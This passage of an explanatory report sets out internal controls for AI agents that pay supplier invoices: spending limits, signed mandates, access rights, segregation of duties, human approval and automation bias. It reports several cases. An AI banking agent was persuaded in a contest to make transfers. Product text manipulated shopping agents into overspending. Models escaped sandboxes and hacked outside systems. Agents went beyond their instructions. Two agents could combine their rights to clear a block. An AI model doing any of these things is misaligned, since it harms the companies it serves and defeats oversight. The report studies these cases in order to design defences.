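4. If the passport requires approval, the software passes the request to a person.
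5. Otherwise, the function runs.

The software signs a record of each decision. When it refuses a request, it gives the agent a reason code and an explanation the agent can pass on. If the checking service is unavailable, the software refuses the request unless an operator has configured it otherwise. Uchibeke measured a typical delay of 53 milliseconds, which would add about nine minutes a month across our company's 10,000 payments. The specification includes the step that passes a request to a person, but Uchibeke's software did not yet implement it.

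Uchibeke tested the check in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't. At the easiest level, with high limits and any recipient allowed, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In most of the failed attempts, the model itself declined to request the transfer. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, despite a $5,000 prize.

The contrast is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't get a payment past the check. It is weaker evidence that the check can separate legitimate payments from illegitimate ones, because Uchibeke describes the hardest level as having a limit of $0, which would also have stopped every legitimate payment. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system.

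*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) used 48 test cases. Of these, 36 were unauthorized actions, such as excessive amounts, changed recipients, missing approvals and repeated use of an old authorization. Eight were valid requests, and the other four tested whether the system detected that a service had not been delivered. An agent with no independent check carried out all 36 unauthorized actions. A version that ran common checks beforehand but did not tie its approval to the exact payment allowed 20. The full design allowed none, and all three versions accepted the eight valid requests.

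In the full design, separate software issues a single-use authorization for one exact payment, and the payment system verifies it again before acting. If anything changes the recipient after approval, the authorization no longer matches the payment. The tests used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues say that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or absent. The results show that the design works as intended in these cases, but they do not measure how often a deployed agent would attempt something unauthorized.

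An agent's authority can also change between scheduling an action and the action taking effect. Our agent schedules payments on Monday for Friday, and a manager might lower its limit on Wednesday. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each authorization a version number and rejecting it if the agent's authority has changed by the time the action takes effect. Under that rule, the bank would refuse Friday's payment until the agent obtained a new authorization under the lower limit.

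Checking each call at the right moment still doesn't stop an agent from splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Uchibeke's sample passport limits each payment to $5,000 and the daily total to $25,000, but version 1.0 judges every call independently. Uchibeke acknowledges that many small transfers could together exceed a total limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

### Signed payment mandates

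Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), other parties to the payment check the agent's limits. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. The protocol is mainly for agents that shop for someone, and its first version concentrated on card payments. It is therefore not yet a natural way to pay supplier invoices by bank transfer, but the limits it places on agents are still a useful model.

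In AP2, the user signs a mandate, a digital authorization that others can verify and nobody can alter unnoticed. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who will not be present for the purchase first approves an "open" mandate containing the limits, on a screen that no AI model controls. The agent later finds a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for the exact amount. It sends both mandates to the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details. If the purchase fits the limits, the provider issues a payment token, and the merchant separately checks the items against the user's conditions.

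AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the available limits, including a range for each payment amount, a list of allowed payees, a date range, a rule for how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and a total budget. The provider checks the budget by adding the new payment to the amount already spent under the mandate and comparing the sum with the maximum. If our company signed a mandate for the carton supplier with a limit of $5,000 per payment and a budget of $20,000, ten payments of $2,000 would pass and the eleventh would fail.

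AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for these checks, even if an AI model does the rest of the provider's work. If a check fails, the provider returns a signed receipt with an error and issues no token. The provider or the merchant can also ask the user to come back and approve the specific purchase, much as an invoice above the agent's limit goes to a manager.

A mandate enforces only the limits written into it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2. The agent for unattended purchases sets an amount range and a list of payees. The agent for purchases that a user confirms sets no limits, so the software's check finds no violations. A developer who started from that second sample would have valid signatures on every purchase but would rely on the user to notice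 a bad purchase.

There is little experience of AP2 in real use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*.

### What a limit cannot judge

Most wrong payments are of ordinary size. Our company paid $500 for missing cartons as part of a $2,000 invoice, and a limit low enough to stop that invoice would also have stopped thousands of correct ones. The agent could also pay for something nobody needed without exceeding its limit.

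Signatures do not solve this problem. Louck and colleagues found that a factual claim in a seller's product text could lead an agent to choose a more expensive item than it otherwise would have. This happened in 73.3% of trials with one of Google's smaller models, and the purchases still passed AP2's checks. The researchers could block two other kinds of manipulation because those left a mismatch in the records. For this one, they could only show the user the extra spending and ask whether to proceed. A stated budget reduces how often the user is asked, but the agent may still choose badly within it.

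Limits on human employees often look better than they are because employees also use their own judgment. Shajari points out that people may hold back from a permitted action if it seems inappropriate in the circumstances, and that organizations can't assume agents will do the same. A manager authorized to spend $50,000 rarely tries to spend all of it every day. A company should set an agent's limit on the assumption that the agent might use all of it.

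The people who set a limit can also be wrong. Gong and colleagues note that a payment system can enforce the authority an institution grants but "cannot make that authority legitimate." If a company approves a fraudulent supplier with a cap of $50,000 a month, the software will allow payments to that supplier up to the cap.

A spending limit would not stop the many harmful actions that involve no immediate payment, such as deleting delivery records, emailing the supplier list to a competitor or promising a supplier a long contract. A company can instead limit how many such actions an agent takes. Uchibeke's system has rules for exporting data and sending messages, and its sample passport allows 60 calls a minute. That rate limit would slow down an agent copying records one at a time, but it would not stop the agent from sending the whole supplier list in a single email.

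## Access restrictions and segregation of duties

An access restriction removes an ability that an authorization limit would only cap. The invoice agent could email the whole supplier list to a competitor without exceeding its rate limit, but it couldn't do this even once if the company gave it no way to send external email.

### Accounts, roles and least privilege

Business software identifies users by a password or cryptographic key and allows only the actions assigned to their account. GAO notes that managers can grant different users different permissions, such as permission to read a file but not edit or delete it. Companies usually bundle these permissions into roles, so that everyone with the same job gets the same set. The invoice agent's role might let it read orders, delivery records and the supplier list, and let it enter invoices and schedule payments, but not let it change orders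 or record deliveries.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its work requires. This limits the damage from both mistakes and theft, regardless of how the agent reasons. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning the use of agents, points out that the same language model can serve as a read-only assistant or as an agent that changes a company's records. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to determine whether either use is safe.

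Access rights tend to accumulate as people change jobs, so many companies periodically send managers a list of who can do what and ask them to strike out rights that are no longer needed. This review is a detective control, since an unnecessary right may have existed for months before anyone notices it. Giving each right an expiry date is a preventive control, because the right lapses unless someone renews it.

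Expiry dates on access matter more for agents than for employees. An employee's resignation prompts someone to close the account, but a company can stop using an agent without any such prompt. It might try out an agent for a month, lose interest and leave the agent's login open for years.

Access rights are also coarse. Gong and colleagues observe that a role determines only whether an identity may use a resource, so an agent with permission to make payments can still propose the wrong amount or recipient. A company cannot solve this by removing the ability to pay, because it has to pay its suppliers.

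### Keeping incompatible duties apart

Segregation of duties divides a transaction so that no single actor can authorize it, hold the assets involved and record it. GAO calls these three parts authority, custody and accounting. Some rights are dangerous only when one actor holds them together. A thief usually needs to take something and then hide the loss, and an actor who has custody of the assets and controls the records can do both.

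| Incompatible duties | What one actor could do with both |
|---|---|
| Maintaining the supplier list and scheduling payments | Add a fake supplier and pay it |
| Approving orders and recording deliveries | Order goods that never arrive and record them as received |
| Recording deliveries and entering invoices | Make a false invoice pass the three-way match |
| Making payments and reconciling the bank statement | Pay the wrong account and explain away the difference |
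| Processing invoices and setting the price tolerance | Raise the tolerance and let an overcharge through |

Our company's agent breaks the general rule, because it both schedules payments and enters them in the ledger. It could send money to the wrong approved supplier and record the payment under the right one. The employee who reconciles the ledger with the bank statement partly makes up for this. GAO accepts alternative controls of this kind where segregation isn't practical, for example because the staff is too small. The company could also have a second agent make the ledger entries, but that would help only if two agents count as two separate parties.

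GAO applies the same idea to computer systems and suggests that companies separate the people who process transactions from those who manage the databases. The invoice agent should likewise have no access to its own permissions or to the settings of the checks that constrain it.

Software can enforce segregation of duties. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for approving the documents that AI agents rely on. In its stricter mode, nobody, however senior, can publish a version they wrote. Every program must change a document's status through an interface that enforces this rule, so an author can't avoid it by bypassing the approval screen.

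Such a rule automatically blocks an actor working alone, but two actors who each hold one duty can complete the theft together without breaking any rule in the software. GAO says that segregation reduces the risk of managers overriding controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion."

Needing a partner is still a serious obstacle for a human thief. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal if given the chance. If people's honesty is independent, both members of a pair would be willing in only one case in 10,000. The thief also has to find a willing colleague by asking, and an unwilling one may report the conversation. But an honest employee who believes a forged letter, or approves a change without reading it, is just as useful to the thief.

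### A separate identity for each agent

Letting an agent use people's logins undermines both access restrictions and segregation of duties. If the invoice agent works under a clerk's login, it has all of the clerk's rights, and the log attributes its payments to the clerk. Software segregates duties by account, so if the agent can also use the manager's login, it can approve its own work while the software records two people.

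Gong and colleagues propose that each running copy of an agent have its own identity, with a registered purpose and a named person accountable for it. If our company ran five copies, it could see which one had made a bad payment and shut off only that copy.

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance on agentic AI from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA, 2026). Their concerns included gaps in accountability and agents gaining higher privileges. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend giving each agent a verified, cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact.

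The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Until April, it took comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper's central idea, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is to treat agents as identifiable entities in a company's identity system, not as anonymous automation running under shared credentials. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. Companies already deploying agents have plenty of advice, but NIST has not finished a standard for them to follow.

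Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organization's systems and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Shortening a key's lifetime from 90 days to one hour reduces a thief's maximum access from 2,160 hours to one.

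Companies can also grant access rights for a specific task. When an invoice arrives, the software could let the agent read that invoice and the matching order, then withdraw the permission when the agent finishes. Charnock and colleagues propose similar limits on an agent's tools, data and computing power. They include computing power because an agent that obtained more than it needed might keep running without human knowledge or permission.

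Access restrictions and segregation of duties are harder to maintain when agents can start other agents. Cuneo and colleagues advise checking that identity and access limits survive when one agent delegates work to another. The new agent should have no more rights than the agent that started it. For segregation of duties, the company should count the two as one party, or the invoice agent could start another agent to approve its work.

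### Sandboxes at AI developers

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the software inside it can reach. It is the broadest access restriction a company can place on an agent, and it can protect systems that nobody thought to list.

Sandboxes have failed at companies that know a great deal about AI. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal models escaped from a sandbox during testing in July 2026. The models exploited a flaw in a package proxy, a server that supplies software to machines inside the sandbox, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems because misconfigured test machines had live internet access. A similar mistake let one of Meta's models compromise another company's systems. In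 September, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

These incidents show that the claim that access restrictions work whatever the actor wants holds only for correctly built restrictions. Few clerks look for flaws in the payment software, but a capable agent may find one during an ordinary task. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, the restriction meant to isolate the models wasn't working in the first place. A company therefore has to test its restrictions against an agent at least as capable as the one it plans to restrict.

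Developers disclose fairly little about how they restrict the agents they use internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reports using combinations of sandboxes and lists of permitted websites, but says that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that run code from a model or another untrusted source. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the unsandboxed agents have access that calls for stronger containment.

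Outside scrutiny has started but is limited. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. The companies gave METR non-public information, but they could redact it and could withdraw without public notice. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluators who have yet worked inside a developer to assess its agents' sandboxes and permissions. They recommend such assessments but expect developers to be reluctant because the details are sensitive.

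### When two agents act as partners

Suppose our company gives one agent the right to correct orders and another the right to pay invoices. When the software blocks an invoice because its price is higher than the order's, the paying agent asks the ordering agent to fix the mismatch. The ordering agent raises the price on the order, which removes the block. Each agent used only its own rights, and neither needed to intend harm.

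*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a way to look for such combinations in advance. The method maps which agents can influence which others and searches for pairs whose separately granted rights could be combined. Finding a pair means only that the two agents could work together. Adding agents to a group never removes an existing risky pair. To remove one, the company could deny one of the agents its right or cut the connection between them.

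In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behavior and its effects, without implying human-like intent. That seems the right definition for internal control, since the loss is the same with or without intent. It also shows why the odds of one in 10,000 don't carry over. If both agents run on the same model and one would go along with a bad payment, the other probably would too. The first agent also faces little of the risk that a human thief takes in approaching a colleague.

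*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rotating AI agents, as human organizations rotate staff, by changing their model versions or the partners they work with. Rotating among copies of one model would do little, because the new partner would have the same tendencies as the old one. The paper also proposes separating oversight from operation, so that the team that trains agents to perform well doesn't set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

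### Why shared mistakes matter

Most bad invoices come from mistakes, and a second party is supposed to catch those as well. Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, or 100. If an independent reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 10 wrong invoices get through. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses 80%, then 80 get through, and the company pays for a second check that catches only 20 of the 100 errors.

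Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

*share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. When errors are rare, a correlation that sounds low can make a second reader almost useless. Suppose two models each read every invoice, and one gets 1% wrong while the other gets 10% wrong. With no correlation, both are wrong on 0.1% of invoices. A correlation of 0.23 raises this to about 0.8%. The highest it can go is 1%, when the second model repeats all of the first model's mistakes, which at these error rates is a correlation of 0.30.

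### How correlated AI errors are

When different models err on the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. Two models that misread a price in different ways will disagree, which alerts someone, but a shared misreading produces no disagreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) recounts a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those legal questions right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time.

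Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation. For nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Adding more judges would barely help, because at this correlation even an unlimited panel would provide only about 2.6 independent votes.

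Using a different model reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.91 between two runs of the same model and at 0.59 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

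Gorbett and colleagues are more skeptical about mixing models. They studied 15 open models, reading verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their text. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. A reviewer from a different family may make more mistakes of its own, which cancels out the gain from greater independence.

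### What happens when one model reviews another

These experiments mostly had models answer the same questions, whereas a reviewer looks at finished work. A model may spot an error in review that it would make when writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models back their own code, which a mathematical tool had proved to contain security flaws. They recognized 70 of the 89 samples as vulnerable and missed the other 21%. If a reviewer did equally well on our invoices, 21 of the 100 errors would survive, far fewer than 80.

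*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports much worse results from a test that used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of the model that had produced the work missed 73% of the errors on average, and the best reviewer from another developer still missed about 60%. These rates don't transfer directly to invoices, because the planted errors included missing features as well as wrong facts, and software decided whether a reviewer's comment matched an error. They do suggest that an 80% miss rate is plausible, and that a reviewer can miss most errors simply because it is weak, without sharing a blind spot with the model that produced the work.

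Song also found that two reviews by the original model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the original model and one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. But this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The cheapest outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

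### Choosing the second party

A company choosing an AI reviewer should probably look for accuracy first, and then prefer an accurate model that is different from the agent's. It should also give the reviewer the supplier's original invoice, because a reviewer given only the figures the agent entered can't detect that the agent misread the page. Using a different model also helps when a supplier hides instructions to an AI in the text of an invoice, since a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on another.

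The company can test for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the invoice price is above the order price" and "the invoice price is not above the order price." If both models accept both statements, they have made the same error. The test misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

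When a rule can settle the question, ordinary software such as the three-way match is a better second party than any model, because it shares none of the agent's tendencies and usually fails for different reasons.

People are the other candidate. On Kohli's task, nine models had 2.2 effective votes and human annotators had 5.8 by the same measure, so people's mistakes overlapped much less. A person can also question an order that satisfies every rule, but can check only a limited number of invoices a day.

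The company could therefore have a second model read the price from the emailed invoice and have ordinary software compare the two readings. An employee would check any invoice where the readings differed. If both models misread $5.50 as $5.00, nobody would check the invoice before the company paid it.

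## Review and approval by people

Requiring an employee to approve an agent's payment before the money leaves is a preventive control. A management review is detective because it happens after the payment, usually on a whole month's figures. In our company, the accounts payable manager approves each payment between $5,000 and $50,000, and the chief financial officer reviews supplier spending after the month ends.

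An approval step relies partly on software and partly on a person's judgment. The software holds a payment until someone with the right login responds, so the agent can't pay while the manager is on holiday. Stopping a bad payment for good depends on the manager reading the request, understanding it and being willing to refuse. A careless setting, such as one that treats 48 hours of silence as approval, can also remove the software's hold.

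### What makes a review real

Suppose the chief financial officer opens the monthly report, sees supplier payments of $20.6 million, remembers that it was a busy month and signs. The signature shows that the officer received the report, but not that the officer would have noticed a problem in it. PCAOB staff (2013) listed the testing of such management review controls among the areas where inspectors had frequently cited significant deficiencies in audits.

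The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, lists factors that affect whether a review is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. They include how predictable the reviewer's expectations are, how much detail the figures show and how large a difference triggers an investigation.

A reviewer should decide what figure to expect before seeing the actual one, because people can find a reason for almost any number once they have seen it. If the chief financial officer expects $20 million and investigates differences of more than 5%, the threshold is $1 million, and $600,000 of duplicate payments would not trigger an investigation. Reviewing each supplier separately is more precise. If the carton supplier usually bills $8,000 a month, paying one $2,000 invoice twice would raise the total by 25%. But a reviewer can't form a useful expectation for a law firm that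 bills nothing one month and $50,000 the next, so someone has to read its invoices.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the preparer did not produce. If the agent makes the payments, writes the monthly report and explains every unusual figure in it, the chief financial officer is only checking the agent's claims against its other claims. A bank statement or a warehouse count could contradict what the agent reported.

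The reviewer has to be competent and free to object. When outside auditors want to use the work of a company's own staff, the PCAOB tells them to assess the staff's competence, meaning the knowledge to do the task well, and their objectivity, meaning the ability to do it impartially and with intellectual honesty. Auditors should not use the work of someone who is weak in either, even if that person is strong in the other. A person who reviews an agent's work should meet the same test and also have the authority to object. Without that authority, a junior clerk told to clear the queue by five o'clock may notice a bad payment and still approve it.

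### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, after three people had approved the transaction. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank meant to send only $7.8 million in interest. Its loan software, Flexcube, could complete the transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full. They then had to route the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it from leaving the bank.

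The trial court's findings show what each of the three people saw:

- The person who entered the transaction saw three fields that controlled where the principal went, and put the wash account's number in only one of them. The software's manual required it in all three.
- The person who checked the entry saw that the principal field contained the wash account's number and also believed that this was enough.
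- The Citibank manager who gave final approval received an email stating that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and replied that it looked good.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without the amount. Citibank did intend to send the interest, so the staff would have expected this warning even if everything had been right.

All three people held the same mistaken belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. Rereading the entry more carefully would not have helped, because it looked correct to anyone who shared that belief. The staff expected the total to be $7.8 million, so a screen showing the amount about to leave the bank would probably have exposed the error. A hard limit of $10 million on the outgoing total would have stopped the payment whatever the staff believed. Some lenders refused to return about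 $500 million, and Citibank needed an appeal to overturn a ruling in their favor.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

AI agents can ask for approval far more often than a loan department does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

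A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. To test whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

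Anthropic sells the product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Even so, the decline over a session is a concern for a company that plans to have a manager approve every invoice. A manager who spends two minutes on each invoice would reach the fiftieth in under two hours.

Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the prompt gave too little information in 31 (some cases involved both). One prompt named a script to run but didn't explain what the script would do, much as the warning shown to Citibank's staff left out the amount.

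*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends that tools show the consequences of an action and whether the user can reverse it. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. That would matter in our company, where a manager who refuses a $12,000 payment has not told the agent whether it may try three payments of $4,000.

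Rules set in advance could reduce the number of approval prompts, but people often choose to be asked anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on each action individually and approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

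Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control. Some of the extra actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and Yan recruited additional people only for the rules group, which weakens the comparison between groups. Neither problem changes the practical point that a "never" rule blocks an action, while an "ask" rule works only if the person gives the right answer.

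### Automation bias

A reviewer can trust a machine too much even on the first request, before fatigue has built up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

The closest experiment to invoice work comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of planted errors such as swapped digits and 77% of planted figures from the wrong cell, but just 31% of planted errors that they could recognize only by applying the task's rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People with favorable views of AI missed more errors.

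An employee reviewing our invoices would probably notice $5.50 entered as $5.05, but might well approve a delivery charge that the contract says the supplier must pay. If the agent made 100 errors a month, reviewers who missed errors at the experiment's rates would miss 18 if they were all digit errors and 69 if they all involved rules. Real reviewers might do worse. More than half of the figures on which Beck and colleagues scored participants were wrong, whereas an employee who has just seen 99 correct invoices has little reason to check the next one carefully.

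Expert reviewers are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

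Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to mislead. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and replaced a wrong judgment with a correct one in another 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so it isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures. But the pathologists had also made their own estimates before they saw the advice, as a good financial reviewer settles on an expected figure first. Our company could easily do the same by having the employee type in the price from the supplier's invoice before the screen shows the agent's figure.

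Labelling work as a person's or an AI's can also change how people treat it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed either to a person or to AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the unfairness left after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label. There was no significant difference for lenient scores.

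Finance staff can trust AI too much or too little. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that use AI accepted a valuation nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. But Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice supported by AI. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious might therefore just lead them to reject more correct invoices.

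### What developers use instead of constant prompts

Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which it made the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Actions that only read files and edits inside the user's project go ahead, while a separate model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, then checks any blocked action again more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it towards approval. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

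Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, though users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work.

An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history, just as "sort out the carton supplier" does not clearly authorize paying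 a disputed bill.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all coding work, but goes back to checking each action when the agent reviews code for other teams. Paying suppliers is closer to high-stakes work because the company may not get the money back. An automated check also has the weaknesses of any AI reviewer, and may make the same errors as the agent. It would mainly help our company by reducing the requests the manager reviews from 500 a day to 20.

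### Approving an AI's match or repeating it

The value of a person's review of an agent's work depends on what the person looks at. COSO similarly distinguishes relying on an AI's invoice match from repeating the match. A manager who sees only the agent's result has nothing to check it against, so even a skeptical manager can't catch a misread price. Clicking "approve" records who is responsible but provides almost no evidence that the invoice is correct.

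If a company relies on the AI in this way for financial reporting, COSO also expects the company to justify how it samples the results and show how it resolved exceptions.

COSO's distinction is generous in one respect, because it also counts a company that repeats only a sample of the matches as not relying on the AI. If an employee repeats 100 matches out of 10,000, the other 9,900 payments still depend on the model alone. The sample is reasonable evidence of the model's general performance, but it does not protect any payment outside it.

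### Reviewing everything, exceptions or a sample

Reviewing 10,000 invoices a month at two minutes each takes about 333 hours. That is full-time work for two people, and the company would save little if they had to repeat everything the agent did. The company could instead have people review only the invoices that software flags, or a random sample. The table is based on an assumed 500 flagged invoices and a sample of 200, with ten minutes to review each.

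| Approach | Time per month | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review every invoice | 333 hours | Errors that a tired or trusting reader overlooks |
| Review flagged invoices | 83 hours | Errors that do not trigger a flag |
| Review a random sample | 33 hours | Nearly all errors outside the sample |

If the manager reviews every invoice, each one gets little attention, and these are the conditions in which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. The company can measure the problem by adding a few deliberately wrong invoices to the queue, after making sure that the software can't pay them. If the manager approves most of them, the company knows that the approval step mainly delays payment.

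An employee who reviews only exceptions has time to read the contract or call the warehouse. But the software does not flag an invoice if the agent has entered the order price instead of the invoice price. Employees also learn to dismiss a flag that is nearly always a false alarm, so the company needs to adjust its rules as it learns which flags matter.

A random sample can reveal errors that nobody wrote a rule to catch. If a company's agent gets 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about two of the errors. The sample would miss most of the bad payments, but it would give the company a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise.

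The company would do best to combine the two less time-consuming approaches by reviewing flagged invoices before payment and drawing its random sample from the unflagged ones. This would take about 117 hours in total. In a constructed example, Song uses a similar arrangement for an agent that approves product reviews for publication. Software sends low-confidence cases to people and holds reviews as pending if the policy service is down, while experts check a sample every day. COSO describes human review as ranging from full re-performance to "risk-based sampling of exceptions," but reviewers who sampled only the exceptions would miss any error that the software had failed to flag.

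None of these reviews would have found the 100 missing cartons, because all three documents agreed. The only evidence of the shortage was on the warehouse shelves, so a reviewer could study the documents carefully and still approve the payment.

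## Reconciliation against independent records

A stock count would have revealed the missing cartons, because it reconciles the company's records with what is on the shelves. The most common kind of reconciliation compares a company's ledger with its bank statement. A reconciliation depends less than a review does on whether the agent's work looks plausible, because the second record can contradict even convincing work.

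### A bank reconciliation with numbers

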